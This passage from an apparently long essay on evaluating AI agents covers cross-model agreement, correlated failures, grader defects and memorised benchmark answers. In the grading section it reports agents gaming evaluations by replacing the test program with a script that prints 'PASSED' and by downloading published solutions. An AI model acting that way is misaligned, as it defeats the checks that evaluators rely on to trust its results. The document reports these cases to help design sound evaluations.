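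### Where agreement between models works well

Liu obtained much better results on mathematics. Qwen3-235B wrote twelve solutions to each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and its most common answer was right on 36.7% of them. Liu then had a panel of four models from different companies, including Qwen, solve each problem once without seeing the twelve solutions. Choosing the solution whose answer matched the most panel members was right on 56.7%. This was the highest score possible, because none of the twelve solutions to the remaining problems was right. When Qwen scored its own solutions instead, the chosen solution was right on 30.0%.

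The gap is only six problems, 17 against 11, but it was 20 points again when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the solutions. Part of it could have arisen because some panel members were better at mathematics than Qwen. To test this, Liu compared panels of different models with panels that sampled one model repeatedly, keeping average accuracy equal. The mixed panels still scored 12.5 to 16.7 points higher on AIME 2024, but the difference on AIME 2025 and GPQA ranged from −0.8 to 3.6 points. The 2024 problems and answers were also public before these models came out, so some of the agreement may have come from memorized answers.

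Perhaps more important for evaluators is how rarely Liu's four-model panel was unanimously wrong on mathematics.

| Benchmark | Unanimous and wrong, share of all questions | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 0% | 100% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge, up to ten options) | 14.3% | 70.2% |

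But on OlympiadBench, another set of competition mathematics problems, the panel was unanimously wrong 4.0% of the time, more often than on GPQA.

The figures for GPQA and MMLU-Pro are probably too high. The panel's majority was right on only 46% of the MMLU-Pro questions, although one of its members, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% on a sample of that benchmark in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. This suggests that Liu's prompts or grading caused many right answers to be marked wrong. Liu inspected the six GPQA questions on which the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong, and found that two of those answers were right but in a form the grader didn't accept.

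The approach also worked on short programs. When all the panel's programs behaved identically on a set of inputs, 95.2% passed separate tests, compared with 52.9% when the panel was split.

Liu found that mixed panels gave more right answers on AIME 2024 than repeated samples of one model, but their level of agreement was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 lower. Adding a second model can therefore improve the answers without making the level of agreement a better indicator of whether they are right.

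### Why the results differ

The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. Liu's panels beat repeated samples of one model, while Kohli's panels and those of Manrique and colleagues didn't clearly beat their best member. Both results can hold for the same panel, and Liu notes that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. An evaluator without checked answers often can't tell which member is strongest, so a panel may still be the best available choice.

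The answer format matters too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* studies how often all the models in a pool get the same question wrong, a rate it calls β. Choosing among the models' answers, by vote or any other method, can be right at most 1 − β of the time, a limit called the co-failure ceiling. Across 67 models from 21 providers, all the models missed 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.1%. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models tested failed the same five.

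The paper then tested the models on the same 79 GPQA questions with and without the answer options. With options, there was essentially no question that every model missed. Without them, there were 10 that every model missed. This makes sense because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by elimination or luck. A panel of five models graded the answers written without options, so some of those 10 failures could be shared grading errors.

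This is compatible with Liu's finding that models rarely share errors on mathematics, because models that are all wrong can still give different answers. Removing the answer options makes it more likely that all the models fail, but it also allows many more different wrong answers. Joint failure is a concern for someone who wants a panel of models to solve a problem, but the variety of wrong answers matters more when agreement is used as evidence, so open answers such as numbers are usually better for that purpose.

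Open-ended questions make agreement stronger evidence only if the models' wrong answers differ, which depends on the subject. A slip in a long calculation can produce almost any number, but models that follow the same convention make the same mistake. On one of Liu's chemistry questions, all four models gave an energy of 1,900 kilojoules per mole, the usual textbook unit, but the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram. On a physics question, all four made the same assumption about how a particle accelerator works and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

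Different models can also favor the same kinds of wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. On the sentence pairs that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the wrong labels were "contradiction", although only 16.5% of all the pairs had that label. In the Colombian test, models tended to miss questions whose right answer was "both" or "none of the above", because they preferred a concrete option.

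How strongly a task leads models toward one particular wrong answer therefore seems to matter more than how many companies' models are on the panel. In the invoice case, a model from another company would read the same request to round only at the end and could easily make the same mistake.

### Agreement where there is no right answer

Open-ended requests show what models have in common apart from knowledge. If many answers would be equally good, correctness can't explain why different models give the same one. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests. It measured similarity in meaning with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers. The average similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 71% to 82%. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both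 wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group of responses compared it to a weaver.

These scores overstate how similar the responses are, because any two responses to the same request share a topic and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still scored above 0.8, the main threshold in the original study. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity.

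Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time example with 15 newer models. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. The river appeared in 80.5% of the responses and the weaver in 13.6%. Of the responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% used the river, so two such responses picked at random would both use it about 72% of the time. On a question with a right answer, that much agreement between models from three companies would look like good evidence.

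However, time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and neither study asked people the same question. If most people would also say "river", the models may only be repeating a common phrase, and their shared habit would not be peculiar to language models.

### Predicting shared errors from how models write

It would be useful to predict which models will fail together without a set of checked answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to do this with file compression. A compression program shortens a text by exploiting patterns in it. If two texts have patterns in common, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. They compared 38 models on 100 open-ended requests, in four steps:

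1. Take two models' responses to the same request, x and y, and calculate [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))]/max(C(x), C(y)), where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together.
2. Shuffle the bytes within each response and calculate the distance again. This keeps the length and the mix of characters but destroys the order.
3. Remove the part of the original distance that the shuffled distance predicts.
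4. Average what is left over all the requests.

If the two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes, and to 700 when joined, the distance in the first step is 300/500, or 0.6. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to about 900 bytes when joined, giving a distance of 1.

Model pairs with a higher final score shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and differences in meaning. The average correlation was only −0.22, which accounts for less than 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. With two stronger methods of measuring meaning, the correlation shrank to −0.13 and −0.11. The shuffling correction is essential because, without it, greater distance was weakly associated with more shared errors. A version that removed each model's general tendencies gave steadier correlations, between −0.25 and −0.28.

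Selecting panels by this score helped slightly. Five-model panels with high diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more correct majority answers. Tieman and Markou left agents and tool use for later work.

### Choosing a panel

Evaluators should begin with models of similar quality. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* tested every possible trio from 15 models and found that on a hard benchmark, the trio's majority answer was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member. When the models were about equally accurate, a majority vote among three different models beat one among three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on one benchmark. On another, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

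The next step is to test the candidates on tasks with checked answers, ideally a few hundred. For each pair, the evaluator should record how often both models are wrong and how often they give the same wrong answer. These rates are more useful than the error correlation, which can fall without joint errors becoming rarer. If there are no checked answers, contradictory claims and the compression score can help rule out some bad pairs, but neither can show that a pair is safe.

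Three to five models are usually enough. In Kohli's panel, five judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and adding the other four raised this only to 2.18. Replacing a strong model that duplicates another may also help. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two with judges ranked 15th or lower. The best swaps increased a measure of the panel's diversity by 25–56% and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. A search over many panels will favor panels that did well by chance, so the evaluator should confirm the choice on tasks not used in the search.

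If the panel judges an agent's work, its members should not resemble the agent's model too closely, because a judge that shares the agent's misreading of the tax rule will approve the wrong patch. Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges they tested gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judge's own, even after controlling for accuracy. Kim and colleagues compared models' answers with a judge's own answers and found that the judge overrated models weaker than itself, and often overrated those from the same company the most.

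For long agent runs, the evaluator should repeat these measurements on complete runs, because figures from single answers may not apply. Two models might diverge over fifty steps, or the same tools and error messages might lead them to the same patch. The second model should also work in a different harness where possible, since a fault in a shared harness can make both models fail.

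## Checking for shared instructions, evidence and graders

Two models given the same task follow the same instructions, may find the same documents, and have their work scored by the same grader. Any of these can make them fail together, even if the models come from different companies and work in different harnesses. Software engineers found the same problem among human programmers in the 1980s, and their experiments are still the clearest evidence of how it happens.

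### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

N-version programming is a method for making critical software safer. Several teams write the same program separately, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the teams would make mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

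Knight and Leveson had nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system from the same specification. The program had to read radar points, check fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those from a thoroughly tested reference program.

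Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Programs written at different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those too.

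Some of the shared mistakes were simple. To check whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also gives a line. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

Clear instructions don't guarantee independent errors. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier project ran into ambiguities, and in their opinion none of the shared faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the new version. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later found that even apparently different logical errors could cause failures on the same inputs, because some special cases are difficult in several parts of the solution.

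### Why separate programmers fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown mathematically why this happens. Among everyone who might have written the program, θ(x) is the share whose programs would fail on input x. Later researchers call θ(x) the difficulty of the input.

Now pick two of these programmers at random and let them work separately. On input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the mean of θ². Since the variance of θ is the mean of θ² minus the square of its mean,

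Pr(both fail) = (mean θ)² + Var(θ).

This is the earlier formula for two runs being wrong together, applied to inputs instead of tasks. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so even programs written by two people who have never met will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose every programmer's invoicing program handles 99 invoices in 100 correctly, but half the programs fail on the remaining one, which includes a partial refund. The mean of θ, the share of programs that fail on a given invoice, is 0.005. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.000025 of invoices, or one in 40,000. Adding the variance of θ, 0.002475, shows that both actually fail on 0.0025 of invoices, or one in 400.

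The variance also makes extra programs less useful. In an example from Eckhardt and Lee, programs fail on an average of two inputs in 10,000. If the programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the spread of difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed, it takes seventeen programs to reach that level of reliability.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to programmers who use deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, and for methods A and B the probability becomes

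Pr(both fail) = (mean θ_A)(mean θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative. If method A has trouble only with refunds and method B only with foreign currencies, the two programs never fail together, whereas programs that failed independently sometimes would. Writing the same calculation in another programming language may not have this effect, because both versions may have trouble with the same inputs.

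### Coding agents on the same problem

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 23 models in five harnesses. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

On a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This excess is smaller than the students' tenfold excess, but the two ratios are a poor way to compare agents with people because, in each experiment, most of the expected overlap comes from a single program that failed about 10,000 times.

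Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but this can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them, as when the points are almost in a line. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

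Ron and colleagues conclude that most of the errors trace back to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis supports a narrower conclusion, because the question about the circle is hard but not ambiguous. They did find an ambiguity in two other conditions, where a program can measure an angle in two mathematically equivalent ways. The specification's rule for comparing numbers can make the two methods give different results in borderline cases. Rewriting the specification would fix that ambiguity, but an agent could still choose the wrong circle. The experiment also can't rule out that the models learned the same wrong formula from similar training data.

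Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 groups of three programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one bad program, since the other 47 averaged only 173 failures. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, and none had more than 419. Voting therefore removed most isolated mistakes but did little against the shared mistake when two programs in a group had made it.

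Joint failures are also common on problems with very precise instructions. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five languages and with three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. Among the remaining programs with errors, 65.9% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The chance figure is calculated as if all tests were equally hard, so by Eckhardt and Lee's argument some of the excess is due to differences in difficulty. Nogueira and colleagues reduced this problem by analyzing ordinary and extreme inputs separately, but difficulty can still vary within each group.

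Majority voting raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. These gains were less than half of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible gain. Changing the language or the prompt made little difference, and no combination of models beat the best single model.

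### Runs that read the same text

Agents also gather evidence as they work, and runs with the same search tool may find the same documents. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, studied how this affects agreement. They ran Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. They take similar hidden states across runs at the same step as a sign of "representational commitment", meaning that the runs have settled into similar behavior.

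On questions where the runs' hidden states were more similar at the fourth step, the runs varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted this variation better, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for the text, the similarity of the hidden states no longer significantly predicted the variation. The simplest explanation is that runs behave alike because they have retrieved the same text. The influence could also go the other way, since similar runs tend to search for similar things.

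Stable behavior did not show that the agent's answers were correct. The average similarity of its hidden states was 0.90 on questions it nearly always got right, and 0.93 on questions it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same answer. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy before continuing. Run lengths varied 28% less than when they added neutral text of the same length, but the answers were no more accurate. Compared with adding no text, the reduction was 15%, which could have been due to chance. An evaluator should therefore check the harness for such instructions before attributing consistent behavior to the model.

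### Graders that mislead every run

A grader is usually another program written from the same specification, so it can contain the same mistakes as the agents' work, or mistakes of its own. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents change real software projects and hidden tests grade their patches. It repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the total.

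| Main problem | Repaired | Discarded | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the instructions leave out | 119 | 22 | Correct patches fail |
| The instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct patches fail |
| The grading software or its environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | Correct patches fail |
| The tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | Incomplete patches pass |
| The instructions reveal the tests or solution | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
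| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only task-specific changes were to grading files, such as scripts that ran many unrelated tests. Another 15 repairs reworded or added to the instructions without fixing a defect. The repairs therefore don't mean that two thirds of the original grades were wrong.

However, some of the defects made every run fail. One task asked the agent to list the applications on a Mac, using the folder name for any application whose own name was unreadable. Agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample" because the developers' own solution removed ".app". No agent had passed the original version, but after Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the instructions, all five systems they tried solved the task.

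Other tasks had the same problem. Every agent configuration failed 18 of a set of 27 tasks before their instructions were repaired, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. An evaluator who saw only the original results could have mistaken these unanimous failures for a limit on the agents' abilities.

Weak tests have the opposite effect, because they let bad patches pass. In one task that Dan and colleagues discarded, the agent had to add a cache, which stores data for quick reuse. The tests covered only its error handling, so a cache that stored nothing would have passed.

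### Four checks

Evaluators should check the specification first, because they need a correct one to judge the evidence and the grader.

**1. A second author can rewrite the specification independently.** They should work from the original sources, not the existing text. In the invoice case, they would get the tax rule and the faulty invoices but not the customer's request to round only at the end. Paraphrasing the existing text would keep that request, and the error with it. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all three, so their independence was "syntactic only".

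The evaluator should then calculate a few invoice totals under both specifications. If the totals differ, at least one specification is wrong or ambiguous. If they match, the evaluator can run the agent on each specification and see whether its results depend on the wording.

Dan and colleagues used a related check for their repairs. An engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution worked from the revised instructions alone, and the team kept the revision only if the engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This check can reveal a missing requirement, but not a mistake that the instructions and tests share.

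**2. The evaluator can give runs different evidence.** One group of runs could get the customer's report and some faulty invoices, and another could get the tax office's guidance and different invoices. Each set must contain enough information to solve the task, or a failure would show only that something was missing. If both groups reach the same result, the agreement can't come from a document that only one group received. If runs agree within each group but not between groups, the evidence probably explains the agreement, and the evaluator needs to find out which source is right.

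Mehta and Datta suggest a complementary experiment in which every run gets the same retrieved documents and only the reasoning varies. This would help separate the effect of the documents from the effect of how the model uses them.

**3. Grading with a second method.** A second set of tests based on the same bug report could easily contain the same mistake as the first. It would be better to have an accountant calculate a sample of invoices by hand from the tax rule, including some where the two ways of rounding give different totals. If the two methods give different results for a patch, the evaluator should find out why instead of averaging the scores.

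Evaluators should also check that the grader accepts a known correct solution and rejects an empty patch, as Dan and colleagues did for all 642 tasks they kept. This is only a minimum, because a grader that accepts the developers' solution can still reject other correct ones, as happened in the Mac task.

Grading should happen in a fresh copy of the environment. Dan and colleagues showed that under the old setup, an agent could pass by replacing the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED". They also blocked internet access, because some agents had downloaded published solutions.

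**4. Reading the cases where runs fail together.** The evaluator should group failures by cause, not just by which tests failed, because one shared mistake can produce many different patterns of failed tests. On one contest problem studied by Nogueira and colleagues, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

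For each shared failure, the evaluator should ask whether the result follows from a reasonable reading of the instructions and evidence. If it does, as with "Sample.app", the task needs fixing and the result should not count against the agent. If the instructions were clear and the evidence was sufficient, as with the wrong circle, the failure is evidence about the agent's capability. The same test applies when an agent repeats a wrong patch, as Claude did five times on the Astropy bug.

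Language models can help find these cases, but people should confirm them. When Dan and colleagues had a model examine failed runs, it flagged 39 tasks that an earlier comparison of instructions and tests had missed. But engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks flagged across both audits. Reading some unanimous passes is also worthwhile, because a test that accepts an empty cache produces no failures to investigate.

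## Checking for memorized answers

Even when a task has clear instructions and a fair grader, an agent may have remembered its answer instead of working it out. This risk is greatest with public benchmarks, because developers gather training data from the websites that host the tasks and solutions. Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if a model has trained on its tasks or solutions.

### How memory produces agreement

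A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, using probabilities it learned in training. If training has made one answer nearly certain, this randomness rarely changes the answer. Suppose the invoicing agent had a 0.98 probability of reproducing the old public fix in any run. The chance that ten runs with different seeds would all produce that fix would be 82%.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't help much either. An agent that remembers the fix can read the documentation first or run the tests first and still write the same patch. The project's name or a few lines of its code may be enough to trigger the memory, and the agent will see these on almost any route through the task.

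Strong agreement can even result from memorization. *Generalization or Memorization* (2024) proposed treating abnormally similar samples as a sign of contamination. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested this idea on small models deliberately trained on benchmark problems, counting how many of 50 random samples nearly matched the model's most probable output. After full training on math problems repeated ten times, this method distinguished those problems from unseen ones with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, the method did no better than guessing, although a test using the model's probabilities still reached 78%.

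Varied answers therefore don't rule out contamination, and identical answers don't prove it. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) warns of false alarms on tasks with few possible outputs, such as multiple-choice questions. One-line bug fixes can cause false alarms for the same reason.

### What a model might remember

A model may have memorized the exact solution, its location, or only a general pattern. In the invoice case, these would be the text of the old patch, the file that does the rounding, and the fact that one-cent errors often come from rounding too early.

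An agent that remembers the exact solution doesn't have to work anything out. One that remembers only where the fix goes still has to write it, but skips the search, which may be most of the work in a large program. Knowing the general pattern is part of ordinary programming skill and carries over to unfamiliar programs, though it can mislead an agent that applies it everywhere.

### Asking for the fix before showing the code

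One check is to describe a bug to a model without giving it access to the program, then ask what needs to change. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models only the project's name and the bug report, and asked which file contained the bug. On SWE-bench Verified, the best model named the right file 76% of the time. On bugs from seven popular projects outside the benchmark, no model did better than 53%. About a quarter of the reports in each group contained hints such as file paths, but the gap remained without them.

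Liang and colleagues separately tested whether the models could recall the code. They deleted the functions that needed fixing and asked the models to rewrite them from the bug report, the functions' names and the rest of the file. Up to 35% of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the published fixes on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 18% on other tasks. The overlap was also lower for newer bugs from the same projects, which suggests that the models remembered particular fixes and not just the projects' general style.

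In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because of such recall. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. All three reproduced the published fix or exact details of the task description for some bugs. When GPT-5 gave Gemini only the ID of one task, Gemini wrote out the corrected rule for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change.

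GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web framework, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Solving a task like this is evidence of recall, because an agent would be unlikely to arrive at that name through skill alone.

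OpenAI's other reason was faulty tests and descriptions, which it found in 59.4% of 138 tasks that an earlier model had not solved consistently. It concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. Its examples show that recall happens, but it published no overall rate, so we can't tell from them how much recall raised scores. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of recall. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

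Asking first has several weaknesses. A model can sometimes deduce a file's name from the bug report, so the evaluator needs a baseline from tasks the model is unlikely to have seen. The questioner can also reveal the answer. OpenAI's questioner, GPT-5, had the published fixes, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. And a model that can't recite a fix on request may still recall it when it sees the surrounding code.

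A model that can recall the relevant code when asked won't necessarily succeed at the task, either. Claude Opus 4.5 recited the code that Astropy's developers had removed to fix a bug, including its comment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread what appears to be the same bug in all five of Mehta's runs. These are different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Changing how the program looks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the programs in SWE-bench Verified without changing what they do. They first looked for evidence of recall by having human experts show each model the task's ID and reveal the bug report piece by piece, without giving it access to the files. The experts looked for correct details that the model had not yet been told. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the patch or its tests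 on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model named only the right file or function, which it could sometimes have guessed.

Chen and colleagues then made four changes:

1. A language model reworded the bug report, a second one checked that the meaning was intact, and an engineer reviewed the result.
2. A translation program gave the project's own files, classes and functions new names. For example, "QuerySet" could become "LedgerSuite". The program translated the agent's commands back before running them.
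3. They shuffled the order of functions and classes within files.
4. They rewrote the code near the bug in a different form with the same behavior.

They limited the third and fourth changes to the files and code involved in the published fix, and ran the project's tests to confirm that the program still worked and still had the bug. Each agent tried three differently disguised versions of every task. The table shows the combined effect of all four changes.

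| Model | Success, original | Success, disguised | Fall in points | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 116% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | 81% |

Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, which may explain why it had the largest fall.

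For the three models that Chen and colleagues tested on each change separately, renaming lowered success the most, by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Reordering lowered it by 0.8 to 3.4 points and rewriting by 1.2 to 2.8. Rewording the bug report made no difference for two of the models and lowered the third's success by 2 points. An evaluator who varied only the wording of the prompt would have missed nearly all of the effect.

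In the two models whose actions were analyzed in detail, 82% and 84% of the extra actions went to exploring the program, and the rest to editing and testing. The agents therefore seem to have relied heavily on knowing where things were in the original program. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions on the original program and 217 on the disguised one, then submitted the same patch. The fix was a short check for whether a method already existed, so the matching patches don't show whether the agent worked out the fix or recognized Django under its new names.

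The disguise lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 65.7 on 144 questions about code in three other projects, while DeepSeek's average hardly changed.

### Why the control on newer tasks matters

Memory could explain these falls, but so could less informative names. "LedgerSuite" is less clearly related to database queries than "QuerySet" is, so the new names could make a program harder to understand even for an agent that had never seen it.

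To test whether the disguise made tasks harder in general, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The success rate stayed at 17.3%, although the agent took 8% more actions. This supports the view that success fell on the older tasks because the agent had lost the benefit of familiarity.

However, the control is small. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. Losing the same share of its 19 successes on the newer tasks would have meant four or five fewer, a difference that could easily be lost in random variation. The newer tasks were also much harder for the model, and the few it solved may have been ones where names mattered little. A more convincing control would use several models and a larger set of new tasks that they solve about as often as the older ones.

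### Using tasks created after training

Newer tasks can also serve as a check without being disguised, since a model can't have memorized a fix that didn't exist when its training ended. But a lower score on newer tasks may only mean that they are harder. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of the older tasks and 17.3% of the newer ones, and we can't tell from those two figures how much of the gap comes from memory. A new bug may also closely resemble an old one whose fix the model memorized. Later models may train on the newer tasks, so the same tasks may not work as a check for them.

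The date of the solution matters more than the date of the benchmark. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, made new tasks from past changes to 140 open-source projects. The task descriptions are new, but the solutions may already be in a model's training data.

An agent with internet access may also look up the fix during the run, and ten runs that copy the same web page will agree just as well as ten that remember it. Dan and colleagues found that one model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking the internet rules out copying from the web, but memory could still explain some of the 237.

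### Measuring overlap with the published solution

Evaluators can also compare the agent's code with the published solution, which requires no change to the task. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) did this for successful refactoring patches, using the Jaccard similarity of the added lines (shared lines divided by all distinct lines). The average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. If both patches add the same number of lines, about two thirds of those lines match at 0.51 and about half at 0.35. When agents wrote new tests for existing code, the averages were 0.08 to 0.11.

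Raghavendra and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of independent work, but acknowledge that the results don't rule out memorization. The refactoring scores are hard to interpret because agents that move the same existing code will produce many identical lines without having memorized anything.

In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) used a task that leaves much more freedom. They had 13 models rebuild 186 public projects from written specifications, starting with an empty folder and no internet access. They then measured the share of each rebuilt program's 12-token sequences that also appeared in the original. Eight models never exceeded 50%. Claude Fable 5 exceeded it on 30 tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 25 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 24, and each reached a maximum of about 98%. Overlap that high in a whole program is strong evidence of recall.

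Recalled code did not clearly help these three models pass the hidden tests. Their success rates on high-overlap tasks were 0.6 points lower, 9.6 points higher and 5.3 points higher, respectively, than on their other tasks. With so few high-overlap tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. The two groups of tasks may also differ in difficulty, so we can't tell from this comparison how the models would have done without recalled code. Even a program that matches the original in most places can fail, because a single failed test counts as failure.

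These low overlap figures are compatible with the widespread recall that Chen and colleagues found, because an agent that remembers which file to open, or the idea behind a fix, may still write its own code. The studies also used different tasks and mostly different models.

Checking for text overlap can produce both false positives and false negatives. Liang and colleagues point out that any correct solution will share some text with the published one, and a short fix may match it completely. A model can also reproduce a remembered fix with renamed variables, which the check can miss. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence. If all ten invoice patches contained the same misspelled comment as the maintainers' old fix, memory or copying would be by far the best explanation.

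### Earlier tests with altered rules

Another approach is to change a familiar task's rules so that the remembered answer becomes wrong. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues, for example, asked models to add numbers in base nine instead of base ten. The models of the time did much worse under the altered rules. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found a similar weakness in two small models when a problem's premises contradicted what they had learned. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for the model with 7 billion parameters and from 64.2% to 36.0% for the one with 3 billion.

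Small models are a poor guide to the strongest current ones, but even those can fail when familiar rules appear in an unfamiliar kind of problem. In *RetroChessBench*, Pricope (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 chess puzzles about how a position could have arisen. The model failed to produce the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools, and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. Pricope hypothesizes that the training data contained few worked explanations of such puzzles. But the puzzles use the normal rules of chess, so they don't test whether the model would recite an answer that a new rule had made wrong. The model may also have failed just because the puzzles are hard.

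Results may also get worse under an altered rule because the new rule is harder to apply. Altered rules are therefore more useful for testing understanding than for proving that an earlier answer came from memory.

### How the results change the value of agreement

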